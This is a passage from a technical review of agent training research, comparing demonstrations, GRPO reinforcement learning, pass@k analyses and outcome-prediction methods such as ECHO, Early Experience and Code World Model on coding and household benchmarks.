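NVIDIA's results suggest that the gain comes from practice at using information spread through a long record, rather than from length alone. Both mid-trained copies of Lightning read stretches of up to 256,000 tokens, many from repositories and pull requests, but the copy without trajectories barely improved. In the longer Lightning run, the share of attempts that failed by filling the context window fell from 4.1% to 0.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. If the attempts that no longer ran out of space succeeded at the average rate, they would explain a little over 1 of the 3.5 points gained on that benchmark.

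### New knowledge or a familiar format

The harness results support part of the view that text supplies knowledge and trajectories supply only a format. A model that could fix a bug through OpenHands often failed to fix the same kind of bug through Codex until it had read more trajectories. *Youtu-LLM*'s separate scores for tool use and for recognising patches also support part of this view.

But "format" can mean syntax, such as the name of the command that opens a file, or a way of working, such as reproducing an error before editing or searching for a function instead of reading the whole repository. Syntax is arbitrary, and a short manual could supply it. A way of working is a large part of agency as defined here, because it determines how an agent uses results to choose its next action.

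None of these studies separates learning a harness's syntax from learning a way of working that applies in any harness. Researchers could do so by converting all of NVIDIA's trajectories to the commands of one harness, without changing the attempts themselves, and then testing the trained model in the other five. The model would mostly have learned syntax if the gains in those five disappeared, and a general way of working if they remained. The gains on Pi and Hermes make the latter somewhat more likely, provided the training data contained neither.

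Even then, the model's knowledge could come from both sources. A trajectory contains code, error messages and successful repairs, so a model can learn both facts about software and habits from it. The trajectories raised the score of NVIDIA's model in OpenHands by 3.0 points, although the fine-tuned model could already use that harness well. That gain is the study's best candidate for an improvement beyond familiarity with a harness, but it is small enough that a second training run could change it considerably.

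## What practice with rewards adds to a model trained on text

The trajectories in NVIDIA's experiment came from other models. In reinforcement learning, nobody shows the model a correct attempt, so it can learn only from differences between the attempts it already makes.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

The usual approach is a policy gradient, which changes the model's weights so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely. If R(τ) is the reward for an attempt τ, the direction of the change is

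∇E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The environment's share of the probability of τ drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the model's weights. A model can therefore learn from a test suite without a formula for how the software behaves.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, the model attempts each task several times. The method compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

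Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Aᵢ is the advantage, which takes the place of R(τ) in the first formula, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model tries the page-count repair eight times and passes the tests twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the actions in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely. Rarer outcomes carry more weight:

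| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an agent's attempt, every token of the model's actions receives the same advantage, and the tool outputs receive none. A mistake in a successful attempt therefore gets credit too. But over many groups of attempts, the mistake should appear more often in failures than in successes, so its probability should fall overall.

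GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. For each token, it uses the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. With ε at 0.2, this term stops raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt once that probability has risen by 20%.

Developers vary the formula. Cursor explains in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) why it omits the division by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts pass but one loses 0.01 of its reward for being slightly too long, the division would give that attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed and the other seven had passed.

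### Why the starting model matters

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The attempts may have produced hundreds of informative error messages, but the update does not use them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight fail is (1 − p)⁸. That is 10% when p is 25%, but 92% when p is 1% and 99.2% when p is 0.1%. Unlike AlphaZero, a language agent therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

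Even then, successes can be scarce. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on command-line tasks, often fewer than 15% of its attempts succeeded, although they had kept only tasks that GPT-5 could solve at least once in 16 attempts. They ran the same GRPO training on the original model and on a version already fine-tuned on about 15,000 demonstrations from GLM-4.6:

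| Training | Held-out tasks like those in training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 34.2% | 1.57% |
| GRPO only | 54.9% | 2.70% |
| Demonstrations only | 38.5% | 5.62% |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 63.5% | 7.64% |

Practice alone helped the model far more than demonstrations alone did on the familiar kind of task, but less on the harder public benchmark. The model did best on both with demonstrations followed by practice.

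The variety of the demonstrations matters as well as their number. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on two sets of about 13,600 trajectories each, one covering a narrow range of skills and the other a wide range. The two models scored about the same after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning the one trained on the wider range scored well above the other. Ordinary next-token prediction can also prepare a model for practice. Cursor gave copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different amounts of further pretraining on code, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards.

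### Whether rewards create abilities or select them

Since rewards strengthen only behaviour that already occurs, reinforcement learning might add nothing that the original model couldn't do with enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k at a large k, here up to 1,024, indicates roughly which problems it can solve at all. They tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using the same prompts before and after training.

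The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In a controlled run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
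|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After practice with rewards, the model was much more reliable but could solve a slightly narrower range of problems. On a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 questions, the original model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved and usually found at least one valid solution, so lucky guesses don't explain its range. The original model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions.

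Three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared were exceptions to this pattern. Models trained with them scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the original model at pass@256 on the other problems, but these results don't suggest a large new ability. By contrast, a model distilled from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its original at every k. Demonstrations can bring in solutions that the learner would never have produced.

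*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. It examines 29 school-level mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts.

Selection can still be very useful. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so it gets nearly full credit under pass@256. In practice, someone would have to find the right answer among the 256, and an agent working on a live system may get only one attempt.

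### Longer training and longer tasks

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues made this case in *ProRL* (2025), which claims that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on varied tasks. Measures to keep the training stable included periodically resetting the reference policy that the model must stay close to. The model's scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These gains are large, but they don't show whether the model solved new problems or solved old ones more often, since either would raise its average score. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also finds that training can still improve a model after an apparent plateau. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0%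 to 40.8% when the marking ignored formatting, which the paper calls a modest but real gain in reasoning.

A second reply is that agents differ from models that answer mathematics questions. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to search for the film to get the director's name, then search for the director. If it is allowed only one search per attempt, extra attempts don't help. The researchers therefore measure success against both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed per attempt.

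They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 200 expert search records and another with GRPO on the same 200 questions, and gave each model 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. The figures show how many of 100 questions each model solved at least once:

| Type of question | Original model | Expert records | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
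| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, GRPO gained five questions that the original model never solved and lost one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarges what an agent can do, but the numbers are too small to establish this. In mathematics, which neither copy practised, GRPO gained three questions and lost three, so changes of this size can happen by chance. A model that solves a question 1% of the time also has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

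The difference between the two kinds of training is better supported. On dependent searches, the GRPO copy solved nine questions that the imitating copy didn't, and the imitating copy solved one that the GRPO copy didn't. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the learning signal, since both copies trained on the same questions. But the GRPO copy had more data to learn from. It made eight attempts at each of 200 questions in each of ten passes, or about 16,000 attempts in total, while the imitating copy had 200 expert records.

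We can also expect practice to add more on long tasks, because errors compound. Suppose a task takes 50 decisions, the original model gets each one right 80% of the time, and any mistake makes the attempt fail. The model will finish about one attempt in 70,000, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the accuracy of each decision to 95%, about one attempt in 13 will succeed. By Yue and colleagues' measure, the model has gained a new ability, although it could already get each decision right most of the time. It could hardly have learned this from the 50-decision task, because nearly every group of attempts would have contained only failures. It would have to improve on shorter or easier tasks first.

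### Recovering from mistakes

Real agents improve less evenly than in this example. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested agents on programming, function calls, database queries and FrozenLake, a small grid game. The agents trained with GRPO stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts grew, unlike the models in Yue and colleagues' study. But when the researchers allowed only a few turns per attempt, the lead shrank, and on some tasks it reversed.

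To find out why, they put a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the same situations before and after training and scored 16 possible next actions from each version. In the grid game they could calculate the exact value of each action, and in programming they ran the tests after each step. They then repeated the comparison in situations where they had just inserted a wrong action:

| | FrozenLake | Programming |
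|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Same, just after an inserted mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Original model's final success after a mistake | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained model's final success after a mistake | 51.3% | 38.5% |

In ordinary situations, the trained model's next step was no better than the original's and perhaps slightly worse. It was much better at recovering, and its advantage grew as an attempt went on. During the programming training, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

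This is some of the clearest evidence that practice improves agency, because reading a bad result and adjusting is part of the definition of agency. It also fits the theory of imitation, because GRPO rewards attempts in which the model recovers from its own mistakes, and experts' logs rarely contain such recoveries. However, a model may rely on recovery where it should have been careful, which is a poor strategy for irreversible database changes or payments. Zhu and colleagues found that varying the number of turns allowed during training improved results at every limit and reduced the decline in single steps.

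In the same study, the original model was only slightly less likely to produce the trained model's individual actions than its own. Over a whole successful attempt, these small differences added up, so the trained model was vastly more likely than the original to produce that exact attempt. This comparison includes the exact wording of the model's reasoning, so it can't show how rarely the original model would succeed in some other way.

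### Recombining skills

Yao and colleagues propose a middle position for command-line agents, in which pretraining and fine-tuning supply skills such as searching a file or installing a package, and reinforcement learning mainly shapes how the agent combines them. For example, an agent might learn to inspect its environment before acting or to abandon an approach that keeps failing. Their training recipe, River, follows from this idea. If training with rewards builds habits that apply to many tasks, the accuracy of the scoring should matter more than the number of tasks.

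River raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four command-line benchmarks from 5.7 to 12.5 after fine-tuning and 19.4 after reinforcement learning. The researchers started with a public collection of about 15,000 training environments and found that more than 60% had at least one fault, such as tests that didn't match the task. They kept about 3,500. For newer Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gain in Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from reinforcement learning was on average 30% larger with the filtered set than with the full one.

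In a test of the theory, GPT-5.4 marked which of 60 skills appeared in the agent's attempts at 589 tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that had appeared together before training still tended to appear together afterwards (a correlation of 0.83). The agent's choice of skills for particular tasks changed much more. If it had used similar skills on two tasks before training, it often no longer did so (a correlation of 0.27). Some of that change could be ordinary variation between runs of the same model. General habits, such as how often the agent repeated itself, predicted success much better than the list of skills did.

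These are correlations, and one of the researchers' own experiments shows that they can mislead. Agents that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often, but when the researchers rewarded checking, the agents checked more and scored no better. A small penalty for repeating nearly the same command and getting nearly the same output did raise scores. Stronger evidence comes from an agent that practised only on debugging and system tasks, in about 800 environments. It still improved on data and numerical tasks, which suggests that practice taught it more than how to handle particular kinds of problem.

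Whether practice with rewards creates abilities or selects existing ones depends on whether one looks at single skills or whole tasks. The model mostly had the skills already, but an agent that can run tests and undo edits still can't fix a wrong page count if it never does both at the right time.

### Gains from known starting models

Reports on larger commercial agents show how much the models improved but rarely why. Cursor built its coding agent Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. In Cursor's harness, Kimi scored 36.0 on the company's internal benchmark and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi scored 65.1 and Composer 2 scored 73.7, but Kimi's developers report 73.0 for their model in their own set-up, so much of the gain on that benchmark may come from learning to work in Cursor's harness. Cursor also continued Kimi's pretraining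 on code before reinforcement learning, and these figures don't separate the effects of the two.

Cursor reports that, during reinforcement learning alone, the average score and the best score out of K attempts rose together on held-out tasks. It takes this as a sign that the model found correct solutions to more tasks. This interpretation holds only if K is large, because Yue and colleagues' trained models also beat the original models when K was small.

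Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QWENGYRE*, isolate the effect of practice more cleanly. They trained Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, to build whole software projects, and 48 steps of reinforcement learning raised its score on NL2RepoBench from about 52.5% to 58.5%. A single attempt could last hours and involve hundreds of exchanges with the environment. Even a very strong model can evidently improve with practice on tasks this long, although an average score doesn't show whether it completed projects that it couldn't complete before.

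### Memorising and generalising

A related claim is that imitation teaches a model particular answers while reinforcement learning teaches it rules. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used directions such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation.

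| Test under the new rule (text versions) | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The fine-tuned model scored 1.3%, which suggests that it kept giving compass directions. The rule was the same in all its examples, so the model had never needed to read it. Reinforcement learning also generalised better to cards of another colour and to routes in other cities.

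The paper's title is too broad, and some of the qualifications come from the paper itself. Reinforcement learning failed completely without prior fine-tuning, because the scoring program could not score the original model's rambling answers. It also could not rescue a model that had been fine-tuned for too long. Its advantage in the card game depended on feedback. The model's score under the new rule rose by 5.99 points when it could check and revise its answer up to ten times, but by 0.48 points when it had one try, so part of what generalised may have been the use of feedback.

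Later work puts more emphasis on the training examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs can match or beat reinforcement learning in some cases, and proposes filtering the examples to narrow the remaining gap. Zhai and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods on questions with two separate searches. Singhal and colleagues' model, which learned from a variety of recorded trajectories, improved even in two harnesses that may have been missing from its training data. Chu and colleagues' result is good evidence about fine-tuning on examples that all follow one rule, but it doesn't show that models trained by imitation can only memorise.

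### When imitation goes on too long

Training on some demonstrations helps a model start practising, but too much can limit what it gains from practice. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments, scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned with eight passes through the same examples scored higher than those given two passes, but scored lower after reinforcement learning. Training on only the shortest examples had a similar effect. Some repetition still helped, since two passes through half the examples usually gave better results than one pass through all of them.

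Pass@k at a large k, measured before reinforcement learning, predicted the final result much better. This fits Yue and colleagues' account, in which practice turns occasional successes into regular ones. A model with a high average score but little variety in its answers has fewer occasional successes for practice to make regular.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, took this to an extreme with a 4-billion-parameter model, comparing two passes through the mathematics examples with 32. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

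| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then partly reversed | 5.4 | 17.5 |

After 32 passes, the model almost always chose the same next word. Its eight attempts would tend to succeed or fail together, so GRPO would have little to compare. To reverse some of the training, the researchers averaged the model's weights with the original's and reset the small share of units most responsible for the overconfidence. Of the three models, the resulting one performed worst before reinforcement learning but best afterward.

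For agents, the evidence is mixed. The same team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for customer-service tasks and then used reinforcement learning. The moderately fine-tuned model did better than the over-trained one on shop tasks (78.3% against 70.3%) but worse on airline tasks (16.1% against 19.9%). Hardly anyone would make 32 passes through the same agent records, so the main practical lesson is to choose a starting model by the variety of its successes as well as its average score.

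Earlier practice may affect later learning too. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compares copies of a model that all received rewards, though only some copies' rewards depended on their own outputs. Those copies learned faster in later training, while the others lost little. This suggests that a learner benefits when its actions have consequences, apart from what the rewards teach it about the task, but the effect still needs testing in large models.

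## Learning from the outcomes of actions without a reward

Practice with rewards requires a way to score the attempts, and many environments don't provide one. For example, a website may confirm that it has received a form without indicating whether every field was right. But the agent still sees the result of each action. When it edits the page-count function and runs the tests, the terminal prints a message whether or not anyone scores the repair.

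Outcome prediction, also called world modelling, turns these results into training data. The model reads the history of an attempt and the latest action, and learns to predict the observation that follows. Since the observation is usually text, ordinary next-token prediction is enough. If the model predicts that the 100-item test will fail after it adds one to the page count, it has a reason to try something else. But a model could get better at predicting the results of actions without getting better at choosing actions.

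### Trying what the expert didn't do

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) supplement an expert's records with the results of actions the expert didn't take. They return to each situation in the records and run other actions there. After the first failing test in the page-count log, for example, an agent could change the expected value, delete the test or open the wrong file, and record what happens each time. The environment must be able to return to the same situation many times, which is easy with a simulated shop but hard with a customer's live database.

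The team uses the results in two ways. The first, implicit world modelling, trains the model to predict them:

L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(sᵢʲ | sᵢ, aᵢʲ)

Here sᵢ is a situation from the expert's records, aᵢʲ is one of the alternative actions and sᵢʲ is the situation it led to. The model also predicts the results of the expert's own actions. It then learns to imitate the expert in the usual way. The total number of training updates is the same as for imitation alone.

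In the second method, self-reflection, the model compares the results and writes an explanation, cᵢʲ, of why the expert's action was better than the alternative. It then learns to produce the explanation and the expert's action aᵢ together:

L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(cᵢʲ, aᵢ | sᵢ)

Suppose a shopper has a budget of $20. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15, and the alternative is a red shirt for $30. The explanation would mention the budget, a reason that applies to other purchases too.

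Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The scores below are the success rates of the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, in a simulated online shop, a set of trip-planning tasks and the simulated home ALFWorld:

| Environment | Imitation only | With outcome prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
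| ALFWorld | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |

Both methods beat imitation with all three models in all eight environments tested, although the smallest gain, on a question-answering task, was only 0.6 points. Self-reflection helped most on TravelPlanner, where a plan has to satisfy several constraints. It added 12.8 to 15.0 points there, starting from 45 expert plans.

The methods also need fewer demonstrations. A model trained with either method on one eighth of the WebShop demonstrations did better than a model that imitated all of them. On ALFWorld, half were enough. This saves the expert's time but not necessarily computation, because each demonstration produces many more examples. The full WebShop set contains 15,464 expert steps, which the team expanded into about 123,000 outcomes to predict.

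The explanations seem to help only when they draw on real results. In one comparison, the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or what they led to. Training on these explanations lowered the WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0% and the ALFWorld score from 80.5% to 74.2%. This shows that not just any written reasoning would have worked, but because the comparison removed both the alternatives and their results, it can't separate the effects of the two.

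The paper describes its data as the agent's own experience, which is only partly accurate. For outcome prediction, the team chose the alternative actions at random from those allowed on ALFWorld and ran every valid action on TravelPlanner. The gains in those two environments therefore can't depend on the model having chosen the actions. The method also follows each alternative for only one step. A model can learn that an invalid date produces an error message, but the records contain no example of an expert recovering from that error, so mistakes can still compound.

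### Starting reinforcement learning from these models

In three environments that do have scores, Zhang and colleagues followed each kind of training with GRPO. The table gives the range of final success rates across the three models for two of the environments:

| Training before GRPO | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8–64.8% | 77.6–83.6% |
| Imitation | 80.5–84.4% | 91.4–93.8% |
| Outcome prediction, then imitation | 91.4–92.2% | 96.9–97.7% |
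| Self-reflection with imitation | 89.8% | 97.7–99.2% |

The advantage of outcome prediction lasted through reinforcement learning. The poor results from GRPO without any earlier training come mostly from WebShop, where the two Llama models started with a success rate of 0.0% and ended at 0.8% and 3.9%, because GRPO had almost no successes to compare with failures. The Qwen model started at 0.8% and reached 64.8%. On ALFWorld, where the three models already succeeded between 8.6% and 25.0% of the time, GRPO alone did about as well as imitation alone.

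### Predicting terminal output during practice

Outcome prediction can also take place during reinforcement learning. ECHO, the method that Shrivastava and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a second loss to GRPO:

L = L_GRPO + λ · L_env

L_env = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The second sum covers the tokens xₜ that the terminal printed in response to the agent's commands. N is the total length of the observations, and λ sets the weight given to predicting them. The method needs no extra attempts and no teacher. The model already reads the terminal output to choose its next command, and the same calculation yields the probabilities for L_env. When every attempt at a task fails, the model still learns from the error messages.

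The researchers compared GRPO and ECHO from three starting points on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Starting model | Before practice | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on demonstrations | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |

The score roughly doubles for the first two models, but from a low base. Each model made five attempts at each of 89 tasks, and the smaller one went from 12 successes to 23 and the larger from 23 to 48. For the model that had already learned from demonstrations, ECHO added only one success. Models may learn some of the same things from demonstrations and from predicting outcomes, such as what a terminal usually prints after a given command. On held-out tasks like those in training, ECHO without demonstrations reached 63.7%, compared with 63.5% for demonstrations followed by GRPO. Using demonstrations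 and ECHO together gave 73.1% on those tasks, so the overlap isn't complete.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted terminal output in attempts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On familiar kinds of task, the 8-billion-parameter model's average loss per output token fell from 0.29 before practice to 0.07 after ECHO, so the typical probability it gave to the correct token rose from about 75% to 93%. GRPO alone raised the success rate on those tasks by more than 20 points but barely changed the loss, so an agent can evidently improve a great deal without getting much better at predicting terminal output.

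The weight λ has to be small. The researchers tried values from 0.001 to 0.2 and chose 0.05. At 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2 training could collapse, with the agent producing output that was easy to predict but useless for the task. In an extreme case, an agent might run the same harmless command over and over. The researchers also left the harness's standard warnings out of the loss, since the model memorised them within about 60 steps and could learn nothing more from them.

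In a further test, the researchers continued training the best 8-billion-parameter ECHO model for 100 steps without rewards, using outcome prediction alone. Its success rate rose by 3.8 percentage points on familiar tasks. On three less familiar sets, where they kept only attempts with valid commands, it rose by 10.0 points on writing Python scripts and 5.2 on a mixed set, but fell by 3.9 on the third. They suggest that a Python error often shows what should change, whereas the tasks in the third set depend more on files and processes that the output doesn't show. These figures are the best results from each run, so they somewhat overstate performance. The model had also already trained with rewards for 500 steps, which may have given it the habits that made its later exploration useful.

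### Predicting the results of other agents' actions

A model can learn to predict outcomes much earlier, from records that other models made. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to do this during mid-training. Part of its data records what happens inside Python programs as they run. For the page-count function, such a record would show a list of 101 items with 10 per page, then the line that divides them, then a new variable with the value 10. The model predicts the variables after each line. The team traced more than 120 million functions this way. These records contain actions and consequences but no agent with a goal, since the interpreter just runs the next line.

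The other part consists of 3 million trajectories by two older models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-235B, working in 3,150 code repositories. A little over half the tasks were real bugs, and the rest were bugs the team had deliberately introduced into working code. The team kept failed attempts because a wrong edit still shows how the software responds. The model learned to predict both the agent's turns and the environment's, but the team left out a random half of the outputs because they were repetitive.

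The finished model resolved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified when it could generate several repairs and submit the most promising one. It had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so this score can't measure how much outcome prediction contributed. It does suggest that a model trained to predict tool outputs in mid-training can become a strong coding agent.

Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA got much worse results with the same idea. They mid-trained two copies of their model on 100 billion tokens, one with tool outputs in the loss and one without, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The copy trained to predict the outputs solved 27.5% of SWE-bench Verified, while the other solved 37.8%. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts was also lower, at 41.6% compared with 53.0%. Trajectories made up only about a tenth of the mixture, so the size of the difference is surprising.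 Each copy comes from a single run with an earlier version of the fine-tuning recipe, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that tool outputs are too long and noisy. An agent that opens a file may receive thousands of tokens that have little to do with its task, and learning to predict them may use capacity that the model needs for its own actions. The researchers write that the method did not work "out of the box", so a smaller weight or training on only some of the outputs might have helped.

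### Training on false outcomes

Training on outcomes gives a model information about consequences, but it also familiarizes the model with the environment's vocabulary and may change how it reasons. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the benefit depends on the outcomes being true.

They took 20,000 steps from attempts at ALFWorld's household tasks by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each step, Qwen2.5-7B read the history and the action, reasoned about it in writing and predicted the result. A prediction earned a reward of 1 if it was similar enough in meaning to the target and 0 if it wasn't, and GRPO trained the model on these rewards. The first version used the true results as targets. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the results among the steps, so that opening a fridge might come with the result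 of walking to a desk. In the third, a coin flip decided every reward. None of the versions practised the household tasks themselves before the test:

| Training | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48% | 56.20% | 45.75% |
| True outcomes | 37.30% | 83.94% | 57.00% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 34.55% | 83.21% | 27.25% |
| Random rewards | 30.41% | 87.23% | 52.75% |

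Training on true outcomes raised the success rate by 25.82 points. Training on mismatched outcomes produced 89% of that gain, and training with random rewards produced 73%. The model trained on mismatched outcomes was worse at predicting results than the untrained model, yet it succeeded three times as often.

The untrained model's behaviour helps to explain this. It produced no action the environment could carry out on 63% of its steps, and it spent about a quarter of its steps stuck in repetition. After any of the three kinds of training, fewer than 20% of steps lacked a usable action, and repetition fell to about 3% or less. The trained models also considered alternative actions more often before choosing. An agent can learn to do all of this without learning what its actions cause.

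It is less clear why random rewards should produce such habits. A coin flip is unrelated to the prediction it scores, so on average it should make no prediction more or less likely, and something else in the training must have changed the model. The settings include a small entropy term, which usually encourages varied output and may partly explain why random rewards led to the most tasks solved at least once.

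The true outcomes had some value, since training on them gave the highest success rate in a single attempt. The link between each prediction and its reward also mattered. When Che and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the predictions for the same step, the success rate of the model trained on true outcomes fell from 37.30% to 28.43%. But the link also helped the model trained on mismatched outcomes, whose success rate fell from 34.55% to 31.72% after the same shuffling.

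In the main test, the prompt listed the actions allowed at each step. Without the list, the untrained model almost never succeeded, and training on true outcomes raised its success rate to 8.95%. Training on mismatched outcomes raised it to 14.52%, and training with random rewards raised it to 14.34%. This reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that better predictions lead to better actions. In a second environment, ScienceWorld, all three trained models succeeded less than 2% of the time, so their ranking there means little.

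The researchers then used random rewards to train an agent that works from screenshots of websites. It solved 80 of 201 tasks at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 70 before training. Its success rate on a single attempt rose only slightly, from 11.48% to 12.66%.

However, Che and colleagues cite a controlled study of Rubik's cubes by Gupta and colleagues, in which training a model to predict the cube's true state made its internal representation more accurate. Models with more accurate representations gained more from later GRPO. A cube's next state depends entirely on its current state and the move, and solving it requires tracking both exactly, while many household tasks require much less prediction.

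### Why the results conflict

The audit did not test ECHO or Early Experience, and its results may not carry over to them. The studies differ in whose actions the model predicted the results of, and in when it did so:

| Study | Whose actions | Stage of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Early Experience) | Alternatives to an expert's actions, proposed by the model or drawn from the allowed actions | Before imitation | Better than imitation alone |
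| Shrivastava and colleagues (ECHO) | The model's own | During practice with task rewards | Usually better than GRPO alone |
| *CWM* | Other models', and lines of running programs | Mid-training | A strong agent after further training |
| Singhal and colleagues | Other models' | Mid-training | Worse than leaving the outputs out |
| Che and colleagues | Another model's | A separate stage, with no imitation first | True outcomes slightly better than false ones, or worse without a list of actions |

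The model's starting condition probably matters. In the audit, Qwen2.5-7B started at 11.48% and had basic problems that almost any training could fix. Zhang and colleagues used the same model on ALFWorld, but they measured the effect of outcome prediction after imitation had brought the model to 78.1%. Most of those basic problems must have been gone by then, so the 4.7 points that outcome prediction added are harder to attribute to training in general.

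ECHO's comparison with GRPO has a similar strength, since practice with task rewards should also teach an agent to issue valid commands. But the 8-billion-parameter model ran out of time on 9.0% of its Terminal-Bench attempts after training with ECHO, compared with 19.8% after GRPO. This resembles the drop in repetition that Che and colleagues saw with random rewards, so some of ECHO's benefit could have the same cause. Researchers could test this by training another copy of the model with ECHO, but replacing each command's output in L_env with one from a different attempt. If this copy did as well as the original, the true outputs would not be the reason for the gain.

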